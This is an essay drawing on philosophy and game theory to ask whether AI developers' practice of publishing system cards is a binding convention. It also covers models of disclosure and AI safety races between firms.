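Suppose every frontier developer publishes a system card with each major model because it expects the others to, and one firm then releases a model without a card. It has broken no contract or promise. Its rivals are surprised, but that doesn't show the firm did wrong. People are also surprised when a neighbour who walks past at eight every morning doesn't appear, and the neighbour has done nothing wrong. Whether the firm has done wrong depends on what a convention involves beyond habit.

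### Lewis's answer and where it runs out

Lewis kept words such as "ought" and "good" out of his definition of convention, but he thought that people who share a convention will presume that they ought to keep it. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, set out his argument before attacking it. Applied to system cards, the argument is that each firm has reason to believe that publishing will serve its own preferences, since it wants to publish if the others do. It also has reason to believe that publishing will serve the preferences of most of its rivals, and that those rivals have reason to expect it to publish. Lewis counted all of these as presumptive reasons to conform. Rivals can see that a firm that publishes nothing has acted against all of them. They will tend to explain its conduct "discreditably", as Lewis put it, and will reproach and distrust the firm. He concluded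 that every convention is also a socially enforced norm.

Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, calls that conclusion an exaggeration. By convention, people mark a bottle of poison with a skull and bones, but someone who writes POISON on it in bright letters instead has no reason to expect blame. A developer that reported all its test results in a long blog post but didn't call it a system card probably wouldn't be blamed either.

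A more serious difficulty is that this "ought" may be purely instrumental, like the one in "you ought to take an umbrella". *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention* (Amadae, 2011) reads it this way. On this reading, a firm ought to publish because publishing serves its goals, and the benefit to its rivals is only an additional reason. A firm that stops publishing has at most made a mistake, and only if publishing still served its goals.

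Lewis seems to have wanted conventions to oblige people even when they would gain by breaking them. He noticed that a person can prefer general truthfulness to a world where nobody tells the truth and still gain from an occasional lie. He thought such cases were exceptional, and that the person's only reason to be truthful in them is an obligation of fair play, to return the benefit he has had from other people's truthfulness. Amadae argues that Lewis can't derive this obligation from preferences. Someone who prefers universal honesty to universal lying may like it best to be honest except when he would gain by lying. Lewis did allow accepted moral obligations to count among a person's preferences, so he could say that anyone who feels the obligation prefers to be honest. But then the obligation comes from something other than the convention.

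The exceptional case matters most for developers. A company will readily publish a card for a model that did well on its safety tests. When a model has done badly, the card is most useful to everyone else, but that is also when the company would most like to skip it. If Amadae is right, Lewis's theory gives the company no reason to publish in that case beyond whatever it stands to lose later.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

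Margaret Gilbert thinks that the parties to a convention owe one another conformity, and that Lewis's theory can't explain why. Her alternative, in *Joint Commitment* (2015), starts from an ordinary personal decision. In her example, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then criticises herself for it. Even if she decided on a whim, acting against the decision is an error until she changes her mind. The decision commits her, though she can cancel the commitment whenever she likes.

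In a joint commitment, two or more people commit themselves together. It is enough to create one that each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and that this is common knowledge among them. Unless they have some special understanding, no party can then cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the others keep it and to rebuke them if they don't. If Anna and Marco have jointly committed to wait until Roberta arrives and Marco starts to leave, Anna has the standing to rebuke him. A robber who shouts "Give me your money!" also makes a demand, but has no standing to make it. Gilbert also distinguishes standing from justification, since Anna may have standing to complain even when it would be wrong, all things considered, for her to do so.

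On this theory, a convention exists when people are jointly committed to accepting a rule as a body. Expectations alone would not create one. Gilbert describes a woman who has regularly given food to a homeless man near her house, without ever promising or deciding to continue. He now relies on her, and she may have a moral duty to go on, but that duty would come from his reliance and not from any commitment of her will. Gilbert also doubts that expecting or relying on an action is enough to give anyone the right to demand it.

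If developers were jointly committed to publishing system cards, a firm that quietly stopped would wrong the others, and it would need their consent to stop properly. This would bind the firm much more tightly than Harman's agreement in intentions, which a party can leave by changing its mind. *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (Gilbert 1993) argues that even an agreement made at gunpoint carries an obligation to conform, because the victim has still decided in favour of something. In her view, the obligation is real but isn't in itself a moral requirement, and morality can override it.

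### Has implicit agreement come back in?

The same 1993 essay describes how people make an informal agreement. Mike asks Jane whether he could walk Fido at three and she could feed him at five, and Jane says that's fine. Each has expressed willingness to accept the plan, and both know it. These are almost the conditions for a joint commitment, so a critic could fairly ask whether the joint commitment Gilbert uses to explain convention is just implicit agreement.

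She denies it. In her view, every agreement is a joint commitment to endorse some plan of action as a body, but people can become jointly committed without doing anything that amounts to an agreement. For example, they might be jointly committed to a belief or a value, with no plan involved.

That reply answers the presupposition objection. Gilbert doesn't need an earlier duty to keep agreements, because the parties bind themselves by their own wills, much as Sophia does. The reply is less helpful for explaining disclosure without implicit agreement, because a joint commitment that several companies formed purely through their conduct would be hard to distinguish from an implicit agreement. Gilbert's theory is better seen as an account of how an implicit agreement could bind.

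Gilbert's account also needs evidence that system cards don't supply. When a developer publishes a card, everyone can see that it was willing to publish that card, but not that it was ready to give its rivals a say in whether it publishes the next one. A company that presents its safety framework as its own policy, which it may revise, looks more like Sophia than like Anna and Marco, and five such companies would have made five personal decisions. Two people talking to each other can easily meet Gilbert's requirement, but it is much harder to meet for competitors who address their documents to the public.

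In *On Convention*, Andrei Marmor (1996) argues that Gilbert's criticism of Lewis and her alternative both rest on serious misunderstandings. He says joint acceptance doesn't distinguish conventions from other rules, since a group can jointly accept a rule against murder as well as one about which hand to shake. He also thinks joint acceptance gives no one a reason to act. On Lewis's account, a driver should keep to the right because the others do and she doesn't want to hit them. Telling her "We have all accepted this rule" doesn't seem to explain why she should care. Gilbert answers that reason requires people to keep their commitments, other things being equal. This only partly answers Marmor's complaint, because she takes the requirement to be intuitive and doesn't explain why it holds.

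Marmor agreed with Lewis only about conventions that solve a problem people already had, such as how to avoid collisions. Other conventions create the activity they govern. The rules of football, for example, create the game, and a person has reason to follow them only if she has reason to play. One could similarly argue that a company that wants to count as a responsible AI developer has to do what responsible developers do. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, points out two weaknesses in this kind of argument. First, a reason to play football gives players only a reason to keep their hands off the ball, but they have an obligation to do so. Second, a player who handles the ball is still playing football. A developer that skipped one card would likewise still count as responsible, so wanting to count as responsible can't explain why it must publish every time.

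### Conventions without norms, and norms without conventions

Southwood and Eriksson argue, more simply, that a convention by itself obliges nobody. In their view, people who feel obliged to keep one also accept a norm, which is a different kind of thing from a convention.

Their main example against Lewis is a group of friends who have lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon. This is a convention, since each goes because the others do, another place or time would have worked as well, and they all know this. But the friends had moralistic, demanding parents, and they loathe binding social arrangements. They enjoy the lunches only because everyone knows that nobody has to come. If one of them doesn't turn up, the others don't think badly of him, and if they began to, the lunches would end. So a convention can exist without a norm that obliges people to keep it.

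Norms can also exist without conventions. Southwood and Eriksson imagine that Moldovans generally accept that one mustn't urinate in public swimming pools, disapprove of anyone who does, and know that their neighbours feel the same way. The norm would exist even if most of them secretly did it, whereas a convention disappears once people stop conforming to it. Under a convention, people also want to conform if the others do, which a norm doesn't require. Australians might accept a rule against going naked on the beach while every one of them would prefer to break it, even if everyone else stayed covered up.

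They explain these differences by function: conventions help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable to one another by giving each a recognised right to demand something of the rest. Accountability is most useful where people's interests conflict and they can't count on others to consider those interests, which fairly describes rival AI companies. If disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, developers might all accept that they ought to publish bad results and all be tempted not to. They would then have a norm but perhaps no convention. They might equally have a convention like the lunching one, in which every firm publishes but none thinks it has a right to the others' cards.

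Verbeek thinks this division is too sharp. He drops Lewis's condition that everyone has similar preferences, and he identifies a convention with people's expectations about behaviour, so that a spell of disobedience doesn't end it. He argues that, on this definition, even Hume's two farmers could have a convention of helping each other with the harvest if they are likely enough to meet again. The rule "help those who help you" is also a familiar moral norm. A farmer who follows it because the others expect him to is complying with the rule, not just happening to act in line with it, and Verbeek takes this to capture part of what it is to act from duty.

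Verbeek admits that the account so far doesn't explain why people resent those who break a moral norm and regard their resentment as justified. A further convention requiring people to criticise offenders would need another to deal with those who fail to criticise, and so on, so he prefers to appeal to virtues. A trustworthy person does what those who trust her expect, and a fair person doesn't let down people who rely on her. He also separates the question of why someone should comply with an existing convention from the question of why that convention is a good one to have. Conventionalists can answer the first but have much less to say about the second.

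The two views disagree less than they seem to. Verbeek makes conventions more like norms partly by redefining them, and his justification for criticism relies on trustworthiness and fairness, which are not part of the regularity itself. On both views, then, a firm that stops publishing has done wrong only if something besides the pattern of publishing makes it wrong.

### How a practice could come to bind

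Several things might turn a convention into an obligation. Southwood and Eriksson note that a convention can change what an action does. Once everyone drives on the left, driving on the right risks people's lives, so it violates the existing duty not to endanger others. People also come to rely on a practice when they make plans. If hospitals chose AI models on the assumption that any serious flaw would appear in the system card, a developer that stopped publishing system cards without warning could harm those hospitals.

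Monti doubts that this fully explains the duty. A duty based on reliance should lapse once a person announces that she won't conform, since nobody can then reasonably count on her, yet we usually think that announcing this doesn't release her from a convention. Fairness also leaves part of the duty unexplained. Suppose that Monti's neighbours all clean the local park on the first Sunday of the month, and that he enjoys the park but would rather play football. In return, he decorates the neighbourhood with his art, which they value more than his help with the cleaning. If his duty were only to return a benefit, he would have fulfilled it, but some of the neighbours still blame him. A developer that published no cards but gave its rivals free safety tools would be in much the same position.

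Monti proposes that people become accountable by holding one another accountable. In his building, the residents tell each other not to host parties after eight in the evening, and the only reason they give is that this is the building's norm. He once knocked on his neighbour Ann's door at eleven at night and told her to end her party. After that, he can't object when Ann holds him to the same rule, because they have equal standing. The practice creates an obligation only if it is valuable for the residents to be accountable to one another in this way. Otherwise, a group could make cruelty obligatory by insisting on it. The residents must also appeal to the practice itself. When Monti stopped Ann from beating her dog, he appealed to the dog's suffering, so this created no new obligation for either of them.

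Monti's account is the easiest of these to apply to companies, because it depends on things they do in public. A developer that criticises a rival for releasing a model without a model card, on the ground that developers publish cards, has given everyone a reason to hold it to the same rule. If it instead criticises the rival because the model could help someone build a weapon, it is appealing to the danger, and whether it is right depends on how dangerous the model is.

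### How to tell a norm from a regularity

Southwood and Eriksson take their account of accepting a rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People who accept a rule criticise those who break it, demand that they conform, and acknowledge such criticism as legitimate when it is aimed at them. Outsiders can observe much of this behaviour. Together with the arguments above, it suggests four tests, though none of the philosophers proposed them for companies. The table shows what one would expect in three pure cases.

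| When a firm departs from the practice | Each firm publishes for its own reasons | The firms have a convention but no norm | The firms have a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give an excuse? | No | It may give notice, so that others can adjust | Yes, or it argues that the rule didn't apply |
| Do rivals or its own staff criticise it? | Only if they think it unwise | They are surprised but don't claim it did wrong | Yes, and the firm treats the criticism as fair |
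| Does it repair the lapse? | Only if it wants to publish after all | It resumes if the others are still publishing | It publishes the missing card or explains why it can't |
| Would it conform if nobody else did? | Yes | No | Possibly, depending on what the norm demands |

When a firm departs from a convention, an excuse is better evidence of an obligation than an announcement is. A firm that says "the card is late because the testing overran" concedes that somebody was entitled to expect one, whereas a firm that says "we no longer publish cards" gives its rivals information. But that somebody may be a customer rather than another developer. A company that had promised its customers a card would owe them an explanation even if no other developer had ever published anything. An excuse is evidence of a norm among developers only if it concerns what developers do.

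Criticism from journalists or campaigners is also weak evidence that companies accept a norm, because outsiders may hold them to one they don't accept. Rivals belong to the group whose acceptance matters, but they gain from making a competitor look bad. Employees who criticise their own company are more believable because they usually have something to lose by it. The company's response is at least as informative, because Hart's standard also requires members of the group to accept criticism of themselves as legitimate. A firm that replies "we should have done better" behaves as if it accepts the rule, unlike one that replies that its conduct is nobody else's business. Silence is ambiguous, and most releases will give no grounds for criticism.

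Repair is the test most likely to mislead. In Verbeek's version of the farmers' problem, a farmer who fails to help loses his "good standing", and the others may refuse him help until he has cooperated again without getting anything in return, so he has a selfish reason to make amends. A company that publishes a late card may likewise be trying to regain its rivals' good opinion. The timing helps a little in telling self-interest from a sense of obligation. A card that appears after a week of bad press could come from either, but one that appears months later, when everyone has stopped asking, is harder to explain by self-interest.

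Nobody can run the last test directly unless the practice collapses. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Social Conventions*, a review of a later book by Marmor, calls the reasons for following a convention "compliance-dependent", so a firm that would carry on alone isn't following one. But a firm that would stop may still accept a norm, because some norms are conditional. Southwood and Eriksson's example is a rule that each person must pay taxes if, but only if, others generally pay theirs. If developers accept a rule of that form, the first firm to stop publishing would break it, but a firm that stopped after all its rivals had would not. To tell a conditional norm from a plain convention, one would have to see what happened to the first firm to stop, including whether the others blamed it before they stopped too.

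## When does it pay a firm to disclose only because its rivals do?

A developer gives something up when it publishes its test results. If it publishes only because its rivals do, their publishing must make its own publishing worthwhile. An example with two firms and four numbers is enough to show how that could happen.

Suppose two developers release major models at about the same time, and each decides whether to report or withhold its test results. The table gives one firm's payoff for each combination, in arbitrary units that cover everything the firm cares about, from sales to acting ethically. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

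| | Rival reports | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reports | 3 | 0 |
| Firm withholds | 4 | 1 |

If both firms report, each gets 3, because the public trusts the industry more and each firm learns from the other's results. If only one reports, it gets 0 and its silent rival gets 4, because readers see the reporting firm's failures but not the rival's, and the rival learns from those failures without sharing its own. If neither reports, each gets 1. A firm gains 1 by withholding whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the firms expect to release only one model each, both will withhold.

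### Retaliation

Developers release models again and again, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each firm reports for as long as both have always reported, and withholds for ever once either has failed to. A firm that lapses gets 4 instead of 3 at that release, then 1 instead of 3 at every later one. Whether the lapse pays depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next release's payoff counts against this one's. If we call it δ, reporting for ever is worth

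3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and lapsing is worth

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Reporting is at least as good as lapsing if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), which is 1/3.

Interest rates have little effect on δ here. At 10% a year, a payoff two months away is worth about 98% of the same payoff today. The chance that there will be no next round matters more. One firm may win the market, go bankrupt or merge before then. A firm that sees a 30% chance of this after each release has a discount factor of about 0.7, well above 1/3.

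That calculation assumes that the rival notices a lapse at once. If the rival doesn't respond for four releases, the firm gets 4 in each of them before its payoff drops to 1. Reporting is then the better choice only if δ⁴ is at least 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.76, and the firm with a discount factor of 0.7 would lapse. Retaliation is therefore better at protecting the parts of a practice that everyone can check. Rivals see on release day that a system card is missing, but they may take a year to find out that a card omits a failed test, if they ever do.

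Permanent retaliation is also a drastic response to a card that was merely late, and the retaliator too loses 2 at every release. The firms could instead withhold once and then go back to reporting. A firm that lapsed would then gain 1 and lose 2 one release later, so δ would have to be at least 1/2. A more forgiving rule does less damage after an honest mistake, but firms must be more patient to sustain it.

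### What the folk theorem leaves open

Permanent retaliation is one of many strategies that could sustain reporting, and other strategies would sustain other outcomes. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Roughly, if the firms can see each other's moves and are patient enough, any pattern of play has an equilibrium with the same average payoffs, provided those payoffs give each firm more than it could guarantee itself whatever its rival did. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits the version with discounting to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who published it in 1986.

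In the example, each firm can guarantee itself 1 by always withholding. If both report every time, each gets 3. If one firm reports every time and the other only at every second release, the first averages 1.5 and the second 3.5. Both averages are still above 1, and the threat of permanent silence sustains this unequal arrangement if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.77. The first firm accepts the arrangement because it would get less if both stayed silent. Both firms always withholding is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor.

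The folk theorem therefore shows that reciprocal disclosure is possible without agreement, but it doesn't predict that disclosure will happen. The theorem is consistent with every firm publishing system cards, with no firm disclosing anything, and with a practice that half the firms exploit. To predict which outcome will occur, we would also have to know how firms come to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

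### When customers punish silence

Like retaliation by rivals, penalties from customers or regulators can make a firm's best choice depend on what its rivals do. Suppose a firm that is silent while its rival reports incurs a penalty that lowers its payoff by r, so a lone withholder now gets 4 − r. Even a small penalty makes retaliation more effective. If r is 0.5, permanent retaliation sustains reporting at any discount factor of at least 0.2, instead of 1/3.

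Once r exceeds 1, the game becomes an assurance game. A lone withholder gets less than 3, so a firm does best to report if its rival reports. If its rival withholds, the firm still does best to withhold, because withholding gets it 1 and reporting gets it 0. Both firms could report even if they expected never to meet again.

Whether a firm gains by reporting now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to report. If it puts that probability at p, reporting does at least as well as staying silent when p is at least 1/r, where r is the penalty. The firm must be at least 80% sure of its rival if the penalty is 1.25, 50% sure if it is 2, and 25% sure if it is 4. A larger penalty makes reporting the safer choice for a firm that is unsure of its rival, but it never removes the equilibrium in which both stay silent.

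The penalty has this effect only because it depends on what the rival does. If customers always penalised silence by more than 1, each firm would report whatever the other did, and neither would be following a convention. There are reasons to expect the penalty to depend on the rival. A hospital choosing between two models can ask the silent developer for the results the other published, but if both are silent, it has nobody to switch to. A regulator will also find it easier to complain about a missing test once a firm has shown that the test is practical.

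### When customers read silence as bad news

An older economic theory explains disclosure without giving rivals any role. Suppose a test gives each model a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If every firm stayed silent, customers would treat each model as a 50, so every firm with a score above 50 would gain by publishing it. Once those firms had published, the silent firms would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. Then those above 12.5 would, and so on, until only a firm with a score of 0 had nothing to gain.

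*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the argument with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100, and he can be vague but can't lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that his words allow, so he may as well tell them everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. If the buyer can tell that he has left something out, she responds with "extreme skepticism", and he discloses everything.

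Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. On his assumptions, it would add nothing, because sellers would reveal everything anyway. He also assumed that the seller was a monopolist who would never meet the buyer again, so that neither competition nor reputation could be keeping him honest.

That assumption matters for conventions, since a seller with no rivals who discloses everything isn't doing it because his rivals do. If every AI developer published its results for Grossman's reason, each would continue even if the others stopped. They would be acting on independent interest, not following a convention.

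The best evidence for Grossman's explanation would be a developer that published a mediocre result when no other developer published anything. A good result would be weaker evidence, because almost any theory predicts that a firm would want to publish it.

### Why bad results stay hidden

Companies do keep some bad news to themselves, partly because disclosure has costs. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu 2015) presents Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which the cost of disclosure creates a quality threshold, and a manager releases information above it and withholds information below it. In the example with safety scores, suppose that publishing costs a firm as much as 10 points of its score would earn. Then only firms with scores above 20 publish. Customers treat a silent firm as a 10, the average of the scores below 20, so a firm with a score of 18 stays silent because publishing would leave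 it with only 8 after the cost. If the cost were 25 points, half of the firms would stay silent.

According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001), Verrecchia found that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing, and in later work that it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a firm more. Safety evaluations are often imprecise, so customers learn less from any one score, and a firm loses less by leaving it out.

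Staff time is probably a small part of the cost of a system card. Publishing one can also reveal proprietary information. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a later paper by Ronald Dye, defines this as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's future cash flows. A finding that a model is dangerous can be proprietary in this sense, because it also shows that the model is capable.

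*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability and can either warn the public or say nothing. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching software, which makes an accident less likely. But the laboratory's rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind, and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often than others do. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence that it is behind. In a wide range of cases, the rival speeds up after some warnings and not others. If it always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up after a warning would no longer be worthwhile.

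Within that range, doubling the reward for disclosure doubles the number of warnings, but it also doubles the chance that each warning makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. An observer who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all accurate, from the same mix of laboratories as before. Ding shows that when a laboratory warns only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings still reduce accident risk on balance, because otherwise it wouldn't issue them. If outsiders also reward it for warning, that reduction is no longer guaranteed.

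The model is designed to isolate one effect, so its warnings certify only a hazard. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, by contrast, combined a warning about software vulnerabilities with summaries of Mythos's benchmark results. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether that announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The laboratory in the model also decides whether to disclose without considering whether its rival publishes warnings. It therefore has a reason to disclose that doesn't depend on its rival's disclosure, though competition weakens that reason.

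A claim can also be too hard to verify. Confirming that a model won't help someone build a weapon is much harder than counting apples. Grossman suggested warranties for such cases. A car buyer can't easily check how well the car was put together but will notice if it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly promise to pay for specified harms. Outside evaluators are another partial solution, since they can check some claims before anything goes wrong.

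A third obstacle, analysed by Dye in 1985, is that customers may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose customers think there is a 25% chance that a developer never ran the test. A firm with a bad score can then hide among the firms that have no score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every firm that ran the test and scored below about 33 stays silent. Half of the silent firms never ran the test, and their models would average 50. The other half have low scores, which average about 17. Customers therefore expect a silent firm's model to score about 33, the average of the two groups. If the chance that a firm never ran the test is only 4%, the threshold for staying silent falls to about 17.

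Finally, customers may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information from a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback. Senders withheld bad news largely because they expected receivers to make this mistake, and their expectations were accurate on average. Someone who buys an AI model may get no feedback for years about what a missing section of its system card concealed.

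Rivals' disclosures matter again when customers can't tell whether a silent firm has any results to disclose, which is Dye's obstacle. Suppose that no developer publishes results on a certain biology test, and customers think there is a 25% chance that any given firm never ran it. A firm that scored 25 keeps quiet, because customers treat a silent firm as if it had scored 33. Then its rivals start publishing their scores. Customers learn that the test exists and that firms like this one run it, so they now see only a 4% chance that the firm never ran it. They treat a silent firm as if it had scored 17, and the firm does better to publish its 25, even though its own results haven't changed and no rival has retaliated against it.

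This extends Dye's theory, which concerns a single firm, but it might explain where the penalty r in the assurance game comes from. It also suggests that disclosure could start with the firms that have the best results, since they gain by publishing regardless of what the others do, and then spread to firms that would otherwise have stayed quiet.

### Trading secrets in the steel industry

These theories show that rivals could disclose to one another without a contract, and there is evidence that some do. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) reports interviews with managers at eleven American steel minimill firms, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. The sample included the four largest producers, six others chosen at random, and Quanex, which some interviewees had described as unusual. Ten of the eleven firms said they routinely traded secret know-how with other firms, sometimes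 including direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers at no charge or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

An engineer with a problem usually telephoned an engineer he knew at another firm. The second engineer would help if the answer wasn't vital to his own firm's position and the caller seemed likely to be useful one day. Nobody kept accounts, but people felt strongly obliged to return a favour, and firms paid attention to whether they were getting anything back. A manager at Chaparral said that firms couldn't visit its plants if they wouldn't let Chaparral's people into theirs, because visits "must be reciprocal." Quanex, which didn't trade know-how, told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the other firms. It made specialty steels, and said that secrecy was normal among its real competitors.

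Von Hippel explained the trading as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let R be what a piece of know-how earns a firm when both firms have it, and ΔR the extra it earns when only one firm has it. Two firms start with one piece each. If they trade, each gets 2R. If they don't, each gets R + ΔR. A firm that takes without giving gets 2R + ΔR and leaves the other with R. Trading pays in the long run only if R is greater than ΔR.

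If R is 3 and ΔR is 1, the four payoffs are 6, 4, 7 and 3. Subtracting 3 from each leaves incentives unchanged and gives 3, 1, 4 and 0, the payoffs in the example with two developers. For any values of R and ΔR, permanent retaliation can sustain a trade only if the discount factor is at least ΔR/R. Firms can therefore sustain a trade more easily when exclusive possession adds little to the value of the knowledge. Most know-how is like this, because a competent engineer could work it out with some time and money.

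Aerospace engineers said they normally traded know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract was approaching, and resumed once somebody had won it. This fits the theory, because rivals don't have time before a contract to rediscover what a firm knows, so ΔR rises. The theory implies that AI developers will be franker about hazards that any competent laboratory would soon find for itself than about results that reveal a lead. Von Hippel thought firms could gain by sharing information on safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry.

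The study has limits as evidence. Von Hippel couldn't check what managers told him about their own trading, although he was reassured that they independently gave detailed and similar accounts. He also found industries, such as powdered metals, where trading seemed rare or absent. The engineers who traded made no contract, but they did talk to each other, and a phone call asking for help is much closer to an explicit understanding than a system card on a website is.

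A minimill could also refuse to help a firm that gave nothing back, while a developer that publishes a system card can't stop a rival that discloses nothing from reading it. Nineteenth-century ironmaking is a closer precedent. Robert Allen, an economic historian, found that firms in England's Cleveland district publicly revealed the design and performance of their new furnaces, which must have helped potential competitors. He proposed several explanations, but the practice still seemed puzzling. Von Hippel suspected that the firms had actually been trading know-how, and published only what was no longer valuable as a secret. If so, the published record would overstate how open they were. A long system card could similarly contain little that the developer's rivals didn't already know.

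### Models of AI races

Since the late 2010s, researchers have also modelled competition between AI developers directly. Most of these models concern safety precautions rather than publication, but both raise the question of whether one firm's restraint depends on another's.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W rounds. In each round, a player acts either safely, at a cost, or unsafely, which is free and s times as fast. Players share a small benefit b each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. Unsafe players risk a disaster that wipes out their gains, with a probability that rises to p if they are unsafe throughout. Some players always act safely, some never do, and reciprocators start out safe and then copy the other player's previous move. In simulations, players tend to imitate those who are doing better than themselves.

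When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, unsafe players collect the prize s times as fast as safe ones but keep it with probability only 1 − p. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. However, safe play spreads by imitation only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When p is between them, the players face a dilemma in which everyone would be better off if all were safe, but the population becomes unsafe.

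Adding reciprocators doesn't change these boundaries, because a reciprocator that responds in the second round is already behind, and whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. In a long race, where the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, safe players and reciprocators do much better. Reciprocators do better than unconditionally safe players when outsiders rarely catch unsafe conduct. As with the discount factor, retaliation works only if later rounds are worth enough.

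*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model, in which two players can commit to safety before a short race begins. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A player that commits and then acts unsafely is slowed down as punishment, either by the other player, at some loss to itself, or by an institution. Players that refuse to commit are not punished for acting unsafely. In the dilemma zone, commitments produced more safety than punishment alone. Where risks were low enough that moving fast was better for everyone, commitments avoided the harm that punishing all unsafe conduct would have done.

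An explicit agreement has two advantages here over a convention in which developers merely watch one another's releases. Each player learns before the first round whether the other claims to be willing to act safely, so it doesn't have to fall behind to find out. Also, only players that break their word face punishment.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, and neither should carry much weight as a description of disclosure. The players never publish anything, and the models have no customers who might respond if they did. Reciprocators already know what the other player did in the last round, which is the information that disclosure would have to supply. In the 2021 model, punishments always work once someone imposes them. The simulated populations contain 100 players that copy success, while the real field has a few large firms that can plan. A single round isn't a prisoner's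 dilemma. With the values in the 2021 paper, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to prefer joint safety.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The analysis is informal and doesn't specify payoffs, but the conditions fit the two-developer example well.

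| Condition | What it would change in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm's confidence that the other will report |
| Shared upside | Raises the 3 that each gets when both report |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 that a lone reporter gets |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 4 that a lone withholder gets |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 1 that each gets when both withhold |

OpenAI illustrated low advantage with USB connectors, since a company that departs from the standard makes a product that doesn't fit most devices. Its example of shared downside was the Three Mile Island accident, after which the American nuclear industry created and funded its own inspector. OpenAI recommended more transparency, joint research, more accurate beliefs about opportunities to cooperate, and incentives to meet high standards.

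How much each of the five listed conditions helps depends on the game. Reducing exposure doesn't change the threshold of 1/3 under permanent retaliation, because that threshold doesn't depend on a lone reporter's payoff. But in the assurance game with a penalty of 2, raising that payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers how confident a firm must be that its rival will disclose from 50% to 33%. A policy of protecting firms that disclose first would therefore suit firms that hold back because they fear disclosing alone, but not firms that are tempted to exploit one another.

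Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants for a race in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The data supported neither the researchers' prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, nor their prediction that people's attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

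The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move the opponent had just made. This result came from an exploratory analysis of 338 people, but it held across different versions of the analysis. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because the main effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version and not significant in another. The experiment therefore supports reciprocity more than fear of losing. However, its participants were individuals choosing between abstract moves, whereas a company's decision to publish involves many people.

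In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer and models two firms advancing a technology that could cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. Each firm decides when to stop for good. While the risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in an assurance game.

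If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival is the type that never stops. The firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but may either stop immediately or race when it is moderate.

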